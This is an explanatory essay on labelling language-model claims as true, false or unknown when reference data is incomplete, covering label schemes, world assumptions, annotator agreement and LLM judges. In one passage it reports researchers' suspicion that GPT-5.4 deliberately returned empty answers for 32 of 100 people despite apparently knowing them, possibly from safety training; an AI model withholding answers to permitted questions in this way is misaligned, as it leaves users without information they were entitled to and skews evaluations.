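# Labelling model predictions as true, unknown or false when the ground truth is incomplete

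## What it means to call a prediction true, unknown or false

Factuality evaluation measures how many of a language model's statements about the world are wrong. In the simplest case, an evaluator asks questions with known answers and compares the model's replies with an answer key. But models also write biographies, encyclopedia articles and long lists of facts, and much of that text has no answer key. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write out facts about 2.9 million people, places and other things. They estimated that Wikidata, a large database of facts that volunteers maintain, had no entry for 63% of them. An evaluator who checks such material can confirm some statements and catch some errors, but the available sources don't settle the rest, and how the evaluator treats those statements can change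 a model's score by thirty points.

### One sentence, three predictions

Suppose a model is asked who Marie Curie was and replies, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1869 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry." A single grade would not suit this sentence, since one part can be right while another is wrong. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), people checked biographies written by ChatGPT and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

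So evaluators first split the text into predictions, which are statements by the model that they can judge separately. In machine learning, any output of a model counts as a prediction, whether or not it is about the future. The Curie sentence contains three predictions: that she was born in Warsaw, that she was born in 1869, and that she won the chemistry prize. An evaluator can write each one as a claim, a short sentence that makes sense alone, with "Marie Curie" in place of "she", or as a triple, which expresses the same content as subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, award, Nobel Prize in Chemistry).

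Only some sentences yield predictions. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) requires a claim to describe an event or state in the real world, with enough detail to identify what it is about. This excludes advice, fiction and opinion. One of the paper's examples is a line comparing betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape. No source could confirm or contradict the comparison, but it should not be labelled unknown, because it makes no factual claim.

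Precision is the share of a model's predictions that are correct. To measure it directly, an evaluator would need the ground truth. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes the ground truth as an ideal knowledge base, a database of triples that contains every true statement about some domain. A statement is true if it is in that database and false if it is not. Nobody has such a database, so evaluators check predictions against the evidence they have, such as documents or records.

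The same survey includes a small record about Marie Curie. It lists Warsaw as her birthplace, 1867 as her birth year, Polish citizenship, the discovery of polonium, several people she advised, the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal. Suppose a judge, the person or model that compares predictions with evidence and assigns labels, has only this record. The judge would label the predicted birthplace supported. The predicted birth year would be refuted, because the record gives 1867 and a person has only one birth year. The chemistry prize would be unknown, because the record doesn't list it, and the physics prize doesn't rule it out, since a person can win two Nobel Prizes.

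### Truth and support

The third prediction is true because Curie did win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Razniewski and colleagues mention that their record lacks this fact, so the judge made no mistake in labelling the prediction unknown.

Whether a prediction is true or false depends on the world, whereas whether it is supported, refuted or unknown depends on the particular body of evidence it is checked against. Min and colleagues explicitly ask whether a given source supports a statement, rather than whether the statement is true in some global sense, partly because sources conflict. Evaluators often write "true" for supported and "false" for refuted in their results tables, which does little harm as long as readers remember which source each label is based on.

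In *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), language models wrote roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. The instructions to the judge distinguish false claims from unknown ones. Suppose a claim gives 1920 as the founding year of a school. If the evidence gives 1850, the claim is refuted. If the evidence mentions only that the school is in Paris and offers art programmes, the claim is "insufficient", their term for unknown.

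Evidence can also support a false statement. One error that Min and colleagues examined was a claim that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards as a new director. The claim matched Wikipedia's running text, but a table in Wikipedia correctly showed only one award. A judge who read only the running text would have followed the evidence correctly and still labelled the false claim as supported.

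Unknown is a common label even when people judge the claims. In the study by Song and colleagues, annotators compared 320 claims by language models with up to ten search results each. They judged 176 claims supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Nearly all inconclusive claims are still either true or false. For example, Curie either ate an apple on a given morning in 1889 or did not, even though probably no surviving document records it.

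A prediction's label depends on the evidence, so it can change even when the facts do not. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the project's website, includes an example article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Checked against Wikipedia, four of the article's ten claims were supported, none were refuted and six were unknown. Checked against a selection of reputable websites instead, five of the six unknown claims became supported. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) indicates how large this effect can be over many texts. It compares verdicts on the same biography claims when checked against the web and against the subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported.

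More evidence cannot resolve every unknown prediction. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), which describes a database of 100 million triples drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reports that the truth of some triples remained undecidable, mostly because parts of them made no sense. Vague relations cause a milder form of this problem. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of Albert Einstein's hobbies. Playing the violin was one, but it is unclear whether going for a walk or eating chocolate should count. A better biography would not settle this, because these predictions have no truth value until someone decides what "hobby" means.

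Anything missing from the reference is false under the closed-world assumption, but may be true or false under the open-world assumption. The Curie record, for example, contains neither Australian citizenship nor the chemistry prize. Under the closed-world assumption, an evaluator labels both false, which is right about the citizenship but wrong about the prize. Under the open-world assumption, the evaluator labels both unknown, which avoids the error about the prize but loses the correct verdict about the citizenship. Which assumption is safer depends on how complete the reference is for the relation in question.

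### Wrong answers, unchecked answers and refusals

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of its first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and telling the model to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai knows his own birthday, so he could label all three dates false. An evaluator whose sources didn't include his birthday would have had to label each date unknown, but could still have worked out that at least two of the three were false. The paper also says that the correct date is in autumn, so anyone who has read it can rule out all three.

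The model could also have abstained by declining to answer, which the prompt allowed. Abstention is easy to confuse with the label "unknown" because both involve a lack of knowledge. When a model abstains, it makes no prediction, so the evaluator has nothing to label. A prediction is unknown when the model has made it but the evaluator cannot tell whether it is right.

A prediction labelled unknown is different from a question the model declined to answer, although published results can make the two look alike. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the Kalai paper, reports results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions with an answer key. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to give a specific answer to the other 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined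 only 1%. Saeed and Razniewski report that, in a random sample of articles by GPT-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% were unknown. The articles state those unknown claims as fact, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini made no claim on the 52% of questions it declined.

Confusing a model's failure to answer with an evaluator's lack of evidence would distort the results in *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026). Giordano and Razniewski asked models to list what they knew about a subject as triples, or to return an empty list if they did not know it. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people. They suspect deliberate abstention, possibly a side effect of safety training, more than missing knowledge. Labelling those 32 people unknown would wrongly report a gap in the evidence, because the model had made no predictions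 to check. The same model also produced 213 triples about 22 of 100 nonexistent things on a list that included the "Valdora Strait". A judge relying only on search results would probably find nothing about such a strait and label the triples unknown. Giordano and Razniewski could count every triple as a failure because they had drawn up the list themselves.

A confidently wrong answer is a false prediction to which the model gave high confidence. To identify one, an evaluator needs to measure the model's confidence as well as label the answer. The simplest measure is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. The answer's tone is a poor substitute. DeepSeek-V3 stated a birthday without hedging in each of three attempts, but it gave three different dates, which looks more like guessing than conviction. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found that three smaller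 open models gave wrong answers with both high and low certainty.

Confidence belongs to the model, and the label comes from comparing the prediction with the evidence. Either level of confidence can therefore go with any label. With the short Curie record as the evidence, the combinations are these:

| The model's confidence | Supported: "born in Warsaw" | Refuted: "born in 1869" | Unknown: "won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" |
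|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right and sure of it | Confidently wrong | Sure of something the record does not cover |
| Low | Right but hesitant | A wrong guess | A guess that the record cannot settle |

This table has no cell for abstentions. It also does not rule out a correlation between confidence and correctness. The two often go together, and Simhi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models made fewer errors once they abstained at low certainty. But neither determines the other. A judge cannot change the chemistry prize's label from unknown to supported just because the model was sure, since a model can be just as sure of a wrong answer such as 1869.

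### Sixty per cent or ninety-two

Suppose a judge labels 100 predictions and finds 60 true, 5 false and 35 unknown. Strict precision, which counts unknown predictions against the model, is 60/100, or 60%. Decided-only precision, which leaves them out, is 60/65, or about 92%. If the 65 decided labels are accurate, the real share of true predictions could be anywhere from 60%, if every unknown prediction is false, to 95%, if every one is true.

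The gap is about as wide in published work. For the random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles, Saeed and Razniewski report a "true rate" of 68.4%, which is strict precision, and a "precision" of 97.1%, which is decided-only precision. *Beyond Questions*, by Giordano and Razniewski, uses "precision" for the share of all triples that the evidence supports, which is strict precision, and reports 67.1% for GPT-5.4. A reader who compared the 97.1% with the 67.1% would conclude, without grounds, that the smaller and older GPT-5-mini is far more reliable than GPT-5.4. On the same test in *Beyond Questions*, GPT-5.4 had higher precision than GPT-5-mini.

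## Choosing a set of labels

Before any predictions are judged, an evaluator has to decide which labels judges can use. A short list is quick to apply, but it gives proven errors and unresolved predictions the same label. A longer list separates them, but it also gives judges more boundaries to disagree about.

### Two labels

In FActScore, Min and colleagues use two labels. A claim is "supported" if the chosen source, in their case English Wikipedia, backs it up, and "not supported" otherwise. An answer's score is the fraction of its claims that are supported. They rejected a label for partial support because its definition may be subjective and annotators may often disagree about it. Instead, they split sentences into claims small enough that few could be only partly supported. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, gives the same reason for leaving out partial support.

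The verdict "not supported" covers very different cases. Min and colleagues took 30 random "not supported" claims by PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, and sorted them by cause. A single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted only 13 of them. For seven more, the annotators inferred an error because a page didn't mention a fact it should have, such as a film on an actress's page. Five claims were subjective, often because the chatbot had copied a writer's praise. Of the other five, one was irrelevant, one reflected an inconsistency in Wikipedia and three were annotators' mistakes.

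The annotators had a third option, "irrelevant", for claims that clearly had nothing to do with the question. The published shares show that these claims were counted in the denominator of the score. For ChatGPT, 50.0% were supported, 27.5% not supported and 8.3% irrelevant, with abstentions making up the rest. Dividing 50.0 by the sum of these three shares gives the reported score of 58.3%. Without the irrelevant claims, ChatGPT's score would be 64.5%, and PerplexityAI's would rise from 71.5% to 85.4%.

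SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, also separates supported from unsupported claims, but it tries to drop irrelevant ones before checking the rest against Google Search. It may therefore remove an irrelevant claim that would lower a FActScore. Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction steps on five texts and found that the relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims. More than half of the removed claims were relevant. One of these gave a castle's construction dates, in reply to a question asking for examples of beautiful castles.

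### Three labels, and how many VeriScore keeps

Published descriptions of VeriScore, developed by Song and colleagues, differ on which labels it assigns. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, say that it separates supported from unsupported claims. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use it to label claims as supported, inconclusive or unsupported.

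The original paper explains the confusion. Its human annotators chose among three labels:

- A claim is supported if the search results support every part of it and contradict none.
- It is contradicted if some result contradicts a part that no other result supports.
- It is inconclusive if the results neither support nor contradict some part, or if they do both.

Song and colleagues tried prompting the automatic judge with three labels and with two. Three of the four models they tested did slightly better with two, while GPT-4o did better with three. The smaller judge they then trained assigns only two labels, supported and unsupported. In every version, the score counts supported claims and treats contradicted and inconclusive ones alike. Later users of the score do the same. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster variant, reports supported and unsupported claims, and *Only Say What You Know*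 (2026) defines precision as the share of claims that are supported.

Song and colleagues merged the two labels because only nine of the 320 claims that people labelled were contradictions. That is a fair reason to simplify a classifier's training, but not to leave contradictions out of a report on factuality, since those nine claims are the clearest evidence of error in the sample.

The word "unsupported" is also confusing because *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it more narrowly than VeriScore does. *FactBench* sorts statements into supported, unsupported and undecidable. Its judge should choose either of the first two only when it finds confident evidence, and the paper describes unsupported content as incorrect. Its "unsupported" is therefore close to refuted, whereas VeriScore's also includes everything the search failed to settle.

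They give three kinds of undecidable statement: those that may be accurate but lack context or rest on outdated knowledge, those about things that web searches cannot verify, and those that combine existing facts in a plausible but unverifiable way. Their hallucination score gives an undecidable statement half the weight of an unsupported one.

### Four labels and five

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Annotators could label a claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". "Not enough evidence" applies when the evidence leaves some aspect of the claim open, or when the evidence itself shows that no suitable evidence can be found.

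The fourth label covers both claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed. Combining them works badly for measuring a model's precision, because the evaluator doesn't know which source is right in a disagreement, while the facts behind a misleading claim like this one are clear and the objection is to what it leaves out. It would be better to label the claim about Alice as supported and record separately that it misleads.

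AVeriTeC's instructions are more useful on claims with several parts. If the evidence refutes one part and leaves another open, the whole claim is labelled refuted. If it supports one part and leaves another open, the label is "not enough evidence". VeriScore's formal definitions have no such rule. Suppose a model says that Jensen Huang founded Nvidia in 1995 in California, and the search results give the year as 1993 without mentioning the place. The claim then meets the definition of contradicted because of the year and the definition of inconclusive because of the place. Merging the two labels hides this overlap, but an evaluator who reports refuted claims separately has to choose between them.

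Luo and colleagues reintroduced a label for partial support. They had four AI agents write investment memos from company filings, then checked 77,272 claims against the same filings. Their labels are verified, partially verified, unverified, refuted and not applicable. A claim is partially verified if the filings support its central statement but cannot fully establish some value or detail. Between 27% and 42% of claims received this label, depending on the agent. Claude Code had 7,613 partially verified claims and 6,679 verified ones, so its precision is 80% if partial support counts and 37% if it doesn't.

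*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) uses a different set of four labels to check triples drawn from a language model. A triple is true if web sources directly support it, plausible if it is consistent with them but they don't state it, implausible if it is inconsistent with them, and false if they contradict it. It is hard to tell "inconsistent" from "contradicted". The paper's example of an implausible triple is (Victoria Street railway station, distanceFrom, Maitland railway station), which looks more like a badly formed triple than an unlikely fact, because it gives a station where a reader would expect a distance.

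This set also has no label for unknown. A five-value scale of true, plausible, unknown, implausible and false adds one in the middle. A judge then calls a prediction plausible only if there is some reason to believe it, implausible only if there is some reason to doubt it, and unknown if there is neither.

### Six predictions under six schemes

Marta Kowalczyk is a fictional bridge engineer. A museum's website says that she was born in Kraków in 1931 and that her best-known footbridge opened in 1969. A newspaper says that the bridge opened in 1970. No other source mentions her. The table applies each scheme's definitions to six predictions about her.

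| Prediction | FActScore | VeriScore's annotators | FactBench | AVeriTeC | Hu and colleagues | Five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Kraków | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported | True | True |
| She was born in 1935 | Not supported | Contradicted | Unsupported | Refuted | False | False |
| Her native language was Polish | Not supported | Inconclusive | Undecidable | Not enough evidence | Plausible | Plausible |
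| She had two brothers | Not supported | Inconclusive | Undecidable | Not enough evidence | Plausible | Unknown |
| Her bridge opened in 1969 | No rule; assumes a consistent source | Inconclusive | Undecidable | Conflicting evidence | No rule | Unknown |
| Her bridge is Poland's loveliest | Not supported | Removed | Undecidable, if the judge receives it | Removed | No rule | Removed, or unknown |

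All six schemes accept the birthplace and reject the birth year, but they differ on the other predictions. Only the five-value scale separates the native language, which there is some reason to believe, from the two brothers, which nothing supports. Both are plausible under Hu and colleagues' definition, because a source that never mentions a woman's family is consistent with any number of brothers. Only AVeriTeC's labels show that the sources disagree about the opening year.

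These differences affect the score. If we leave out the opinion and count plausible predictions as correct, the labels of Hu and colleagues give at least three correct predictions out of five, and the five-value scale gives two. AVeriTeC's labels, which have no plausible category, give one.

The schemes would disagree again about a seventh prediction, that Kowalczyk won an Olympic fencing medal. VeriScore's annotators would call it inconclusive, and on the five-value scale it would be implausible. AVeriTeC's annotators may choose refuted if they find evidence that a claim is unlikely, even if the evidence is not conclusive. One AVeriTeC example is "Shakira is Canadian". Sources describe her as Colombian, and none of the many sources about her mentions a tie to Canada. AVeriTeC's "refuted" therefore includes some predictions that would be implausible under another scheme.

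### Why a prediction ends up unknown

There are at least six reasons a judge may be unable to decide whether a prediction is true or false. Some of them are no evidence of whether the model knows its subject, and an evaluator should deal with those before calculating a score.

**Opinions.** An opinion makes no factual claim, so it should be removed before scoring, as in AVeriTeC and VeriScore. FactBench keeps some borderline statements, such as that the difference in memory bandwidth between two graphics cards is "relatively small". Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had no better factual precision than the 70-billion version. They attribute this to the larger model's more subjective answers, which led to more undecidable labels, so the result reflects its style more than its knowledge.

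Excluding "not applicable" claims from the total can reverse a ranking, as figures from Luo and colleagues show. Their "not applicable" label, for content outside direct factual verification, covered 19% of the claims by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 8% of those by Claude Code. If verified and partially verified claims both count as correct, Claude Code leads by 79.8% to 73.9% across all claims, but Codex leads by 91.4% to 87.1% when the "not applicable" claims are excluded. An evaluator who excludes items should therefore publish how many came from each model.

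Sometimes a claim is vague only because the extraction step dropped context that the model had given. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith argues for government regulation. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a judge may find evidence that he opposes regulating AI and wrongly label the claim false. The evaluator should restore the missing context and judge the claim again.

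At other times the model's own sentence is unclear. Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction tool, Claimify, discards a sentence if the context doesn't show which of several meanings is right, even when other parts of the sentence are clear. This avoids arbitrary verdicts, but it means that a model that writes vaguely has fewer of its sentences checked. A separate label such as "unclear" is better, because the evaluator can leave these predictions out of the precision calculation and still report how often each model produces them.

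**No source covers the statement.** The two brothers are an example of this case, which is what "unknown" should mean in its narrow sense. The prediction is clear and has a truth value, but the evidence doesn't show whether it is true or false. The prediction has to stay in the set because the model may have invented it.

**Sources conflict.** This reason deserves its own label because the evaluator must decide which source to trust, as with the bridge, whereas more searching may settle the number of brothers. Conflicts seem to be rare. Song and colleagues found seven among 320 claims, and AVeriTeC's broader label covers 6% to 8% of claims in each part of the dataset. The label is also hard to assign automatically. Even with evidence that people had collected, AVeriTeC's baseline classifier had an F1 score of 0.15 for that broader label, compared with 0.59 for "not enough evidence" and 0.74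 for "refuted". F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

**The truth changes with time.** AVeriTeC's annotators may also use the conflict label for claims whose truth has changed. Their example is "Alice is a strong supporter of industrial subsidies", when she supports them now but used to oppose them. Adding a date usually removes the conflict, because the claim is supported for today and refuted for the earlier period. The claim that Alice has *always* supported subsidies is refuted. The evaluator needs a rule for undated statements, and the natural one is to judge them as of the day the model wrote them.

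**The event has not happened yet.** AVeriTeC discards forecasts along with opinions. An evaluator can also set forecasts aside and label them once the date has passed, but they don't belong in the current score. Two similar kinds of claim do belong in it. A claim that a company *has announced* a factory for 2030 is about the announcement, which a judge can check now. A claim that describes a future event as if it had already taken place is false. Luo and colleagues warn that a judge may miss this error. Their evidence for each memo came from filings for one reporting period, so a statement about a later period could be labelled unverified because nothing in the filings contradicts it.

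Of the six cases, opinions and forecasts should be removed from the set before scoring, and adding a date should turn most changing facts into ordinary ones. Conflicts and unclear wording deserve their own labels. "Unknown" then covers only clear predictions that the evidence doesn't address.

### What "plausible" might mean

Judges use "plausible" for two different situations. In the first, the judge has weak evidence about the person herself. For example, a letter might mention that Kowalczyk attended a Polish-language primary school. This suggests that her native language was Polish, although children of other backgrounds also attended such schools. In the second, the judge has only her name and birthplace. "Polish" is still a sensible answer, but it comes from general knowledge about people with such names who were born in Kraków. A model that had never encountered Kowalczyk in its training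 data could produce it just as easily.

Hu and colleagues define the label as consistent with the sources but not stated in them, which covers both situations. They apply a similar label, plausible, to whole entries that are likely to be real but that web sources don't confirm. One example is John Martin, described as an American statesman who represented South Carolina in the Continental Congress.

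There is a good case for the label. Without it, "her native language was Polish" and "her native language was Finnish" are both unknown, although anyone would think the first more likely. A reviewer with time to check only fifty unknown predictions would want to know which ones look doubtful. Leaving the label out may also be unfair to the model. AVeriTeC lets annotators refute a claim that is very unlikely, but has no matching label for one that is very likely. If background knowledge can count against a model but never for it, the results will be biased towards finding errors.

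Counting plausible predictions as true gives credit for guessing. Suppose a model predicts the native language of 100 obscure people from a country where 90% of the population grow up with the majority language, and it names that language every time. No source mentions the native language of any of them. A judge would find all 100 predictions plausible, so the model's precision would be 100%, even though about ten predictions are wrong and none required any information about the person beyond their country. The wrong predictions are all about speakers of minority languages, for whom the information would have been most useful.

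An automatic judge makes this worse. If the model and the judge learned the same associations between names and languages from similar text, the judge will label the guesses the model tends to make as true, and the label will then measure how typical a prediction is.

I think the objection rules out counting plausible predictions as true, but the evaluator can still keep "plausible" as a subcategory of "unknown", which helps with sorting and never adds to precision. The judge should also have to quote the passage that makes the prediction likely. The prediction is a guess if the passage would make it equally likely for anyone with a similar name and background. If the passage contains something specific to the subject, it is weak evidence, and the evaluator can report such cases separately.

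### Agreement between annotators

If two careful people often choose different labels for the same prediction, the distinction between those labels is not very useful. Studies report agreement either as raw agreement, the share of items with matching labels, or as kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Study | Labels available | Reported agreement |
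|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Three, including irrelevant | 88% to 96%, depending on the model |
| Song and colleagues | Three | All three annotators agreed on 82%; kappa 0.73 |
| Schlichtkrull and colleagues | Four, including conflict | Kappa 0.62 or 0.50, depending on the correction for chance |
| Hu and colleagues | Four, including plausible | 90% |

In the first three rows, agreement falls as the number of labels rises, but the studies also differ in their claims and procedures, so the number of labels may not be the cause. AVeriTeC's second group of annotators had to search for evidence again, so some of their disagreements were probably about what they had found. None of these studies tested the effect of the number of labels directly by having people label the same claims, with the same evidence, using a short list and then a long one.

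The two annotators in the last row agreed on 90% of the triples, but they would have agreed on about 85% by chance. This is because one called 94.5% of the triples true and the other 90%. The resulting kappa is roughly a third. The annotators could agree poorly on the rarer labels without lowering overall agreement much.

Hu and colleagues also compared three language models as judges, and the results show the trouble with "plausible" more clearly. The judges labelled fairly similar shares of the triples true, between 76% and 84%. Llama 4 Scout labelled none plausible and 19.9% false, while Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 19.2% plausible and 1.7% false, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 11.7% plausible and 1.4% false. Hu and colleagues think much of the gap arose because Llama used fixed search queries while the others wrote their own. But even Claude and Gemini differed by 7.5 points on "plausible",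 compared with 0.3 points on "false".

Deciding what counts as a factual claim also takes practice. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators sort 6,490 sentences by whether they contained one. Agreement, measured on a scale similar to kappa, was only 0.44 when they first practised. Once they had discussed their disagreements, it reached 0.72 by the last round.

The most troublesome boundary, between false and unknown, is a long-standing problem in fact-checking. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on four fact-checking datasets and examined a sample of the errors. In all four datasets, they found cases that could not be clearly labelled either "refuted" or "not enough information". When two annotators relabelled sampled errors, their kappa was only 0.55. Errors are probably harder to label than average claims,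 and the researchers caution against treating their sample as an estimate for whole datasets. Still, they regard differences of less than about five points between systems as within the noise of the labels.

Two-label schemes avoid the boundary between unknown and false by combining the two into one category. With three labels, moving the boundary affects some measures but not others. If a stricter judge moved five of the unknown predictions in the earlier example (60 true, 5 false and 35 unknown) to false, strict precision would stay at 60%, but decided-only precision would fall from 92% to 86%.

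## Choosing the evidence and deciding what its silence means

The boundary between false and unknown depends partly on how an evaluator treats claims that the evidence doesn't mention. For example, suppose a database entry for Elena Marsh, a fictional botanist, gives Leeds as her birthplace, lists one child, Ruth, and has nothing under awards. A language model writes that Marsh also had a son called Daniel. The model may have invented him, or the people who compiled the entry may not have known about him.

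### Three rules for the missing son

Daniel's absence from the entry makes the prediction false under the closed-world assumption and unknown under the open-world assumption. In *Knowledge Vault*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014) describe a compromise called the local closed-world assumption. Their system at Google extracted 1.6 billion candidate triples from web pages, and they used Freebase, a large public database of facts, to label triples automatically. They thought it dangerous to treat everything missing from Freebase as false, because Freebase had no birthplace for 71% of the people in it and no nationality for 75%.

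The rule applies to one subject and one relation at a time, such as Marsh and her children. O(s, p) is the set of values that the reference lists for subject s and relation p. A predicted value is true if it belongs to O(s, p). It is false if O(s, p) contains other values but not this one. If O(s, p) is empty, the evaluator leaves the prediction out.

| Prediction about Marsh | Closed world | Open world | Local closed world |
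|---|---|---|---|
| She had a child called Ruth | True | True | True |
| She was born in York | False | False, given that a person has one birthplace | False |
| She had a child called Daniel | False | Unknown | False |
| She won a botany medal | False | Unknown | Left out |

The open-world verdict on York needs the extra condition because, as Razniewski and colleagues point out, the open-world assumption alone never allows the answer "no".

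The choice of rule can greatly change a score. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions about people's children and awards. Forty match a value in the database, 30 give a new value where the database lists at least one other, and 30 concern people for whom the database lists nothing. Precision is 40% under the closed-world rule and 40/70, or 57%, under the local rule. Under the open-world rule, strict precision is 40% and decided-only precision is 100%, because unmatched predictions are labelled unknown, never false. If 35 of the 60 unmatched predictions are true, the model's real precision is 75%, which is 18 percentage points above the closest of these scores.

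The local rule assumes that whoever entered one value entered them all. That is reasonable for birthplaces, but often wrong for relations with many values. Dong and colleagues note that Freebase often listed only the top five or so actors in a film, while most films have a cast of 10 to 20. If a model correctly named all 15 members of a cast, the rule would mark five predictions true and ten false, for a measured precision of 33%. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with Marsh's children.

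The rule can also mislabel predictions for relations with a single value. If Freebase gives Honolulu as Barack Obama's birthplace and a system predicts Hawaii, the rule, taken literally, labels the prediction false. Dong and colleagues used geographical knowledge to accept such answers, but had not yet extended this to other relations, for example by accepting "politician" for someone listed as a president. The correct value can also change over time. Eric Schmidt and Larry Page were chief executives of Google at different times, so a reference that lists only Page would make the true statement that Schmidt held the post in 2005 look false.

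Leaving out predictions about empty entries can make the test unrepresentative. For birthplaces in Freebase, it removes 71% of people. Those who remain are probably better known on average, and a language model's training data probably contains more about them. The score may be accurate for them but a poor guide to the model's accuracy on everyone else.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule by asking people to research triples from ten relations and label them true, false or unknown. They discarded the 305 triples labelled unknown. They then used the rule's labels and the human labels separately to measure the probability that their system would rank a random true triple above a random false one. For the full system, this probability was 0.959 with the rule's labels and 0.869 with the human labels. They considered the drop small enough to justify the rule indirectly.

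The size of the drop varied between parts of the system. One part, which predicted new facts from patterns in Freebase alone, scored 0.943 with the rule's labels and 0.843 with human labels. Another, which read web pages, fell only from 0.872 to 0.852. The part based on Freebase therefore looked clearly better under the rule but was slightly worse under human labels, probably because it had learned which facts Freebase tends to contain, which raises its score under the rule. An evaluator who uses the rule to compare models could therefore prefer the one that best reproduces the gaps in the reference.

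### Finding out whether a list is complete

An evaluator can make different assumptions about missing values for different queries to the same database. Razniewski and colleagues define completeness for one query at a time. A database is complete for "awards won by Marie Curie" if it returns the same list as an ideal database would. Its recall for that query is the share of the ideal list that it contains. The same database can be complete for birthplaces and very incomplete for children, so the evaluator can label predictions missing from the database as false for birthplaces and unknown for children.

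Some records are complete because of how people create them. The survey's examples include a company's list of its employees, the membership of major sports leagues, and a university's register of students, who must sign up formally. Curators can also certify that a list is complete, for example by recording that they have entered every winner of a prize.

Without a certificate, the evaluator can look for a stated total. One of the survey's examples is the sentence "the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to 218 individuals". If a database contains 218 winners, any further candidate is wrong until the next award. Similarly, if an obituary mentions Marsh's two children, the database is missing one. The prediction about Daniel is still unknown, since the other child might be called Simon, but it now has some indirect support. If the obituary instead calls Ruth an only child, the prediction is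 false.

Two incomplete lists can also give an estimate of the total. Suppose one database lists 60 winners of a prize, another lists 50, and 30 names appear in both. The larger list contains 30 of the 50 names on the smaller one, or 60%. If the lists are independent samples, the larger list probably contains about 60% of all winners, so there are about 100 winners. Together the databases list 80 of them. Independence is a strong assumption. If both databases copied from the same web page, they will share most of their names and look far more complete than they are.

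The survey also mentions weaker signs of whether data is complete. A list that has almost stopped growing may be nearly complete. An entry that lacks something most similar entries have, such as a Nobel laureate with no university listed, is probably incomplete. These signs help an evaluator decide which relations to treat as complete, but they don't justify marking a particular missing value false.

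### Whether a model can judge completeness

The judge is often a language model reading search results. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu et al., 2026) tests whether models can tell when missing information justifies a negative answer. In one example, the question is whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model is given a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the answer is no. If it shows the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown. If it is a complete index of the main track only, the answer is still unknown, because such a paper could be in another track.

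Silence in the evidence can justify a "no" only if the evidence is complete for some scope and that scope includes everything the question asks about. An obituary that calls Ruth an "only daughter" is complete for daughters but doesn't rule out a son, so it can't justify a "no" when the question is whether Ruth had siblings.

The main test contained 2,500 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair had the same question and listed facts, but only one had evidence complete enough to justify "no". The researchers tested three fairly small models with several instructions. For each model, the table shows the share of "unknown" cases in which the model wrongly answered "no", followed after the slash by the share of "no" cases in which the model wrongly answered "unknown".

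| Instruction | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and evidence only | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule stated | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule stated, reason step by step | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule stated, prefer "unknown" | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |

Without help, all three models answered "no" too often. Stating the rule helped, but telling the models to prefer "unknown" mostly replaced wrong "no" answers with wrong "unknown" answers.

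The wording of the evidence mattered more. When the text explicitly marked a list as complete or partial, and the models had the rule and reasoned step by step, they got both halves of a pair right 95% to 100% of the time. When they had to infer completeness from the kind of source, the rate fell to between 6% and 15%. Nearly all the errors were on partial lists. In the four main conditions, the models recognised at least 82% of the implicitly complete lists but at most 28% of the implicitly partial ones. They seem to treat a list as complete unless the text marks it as partial.

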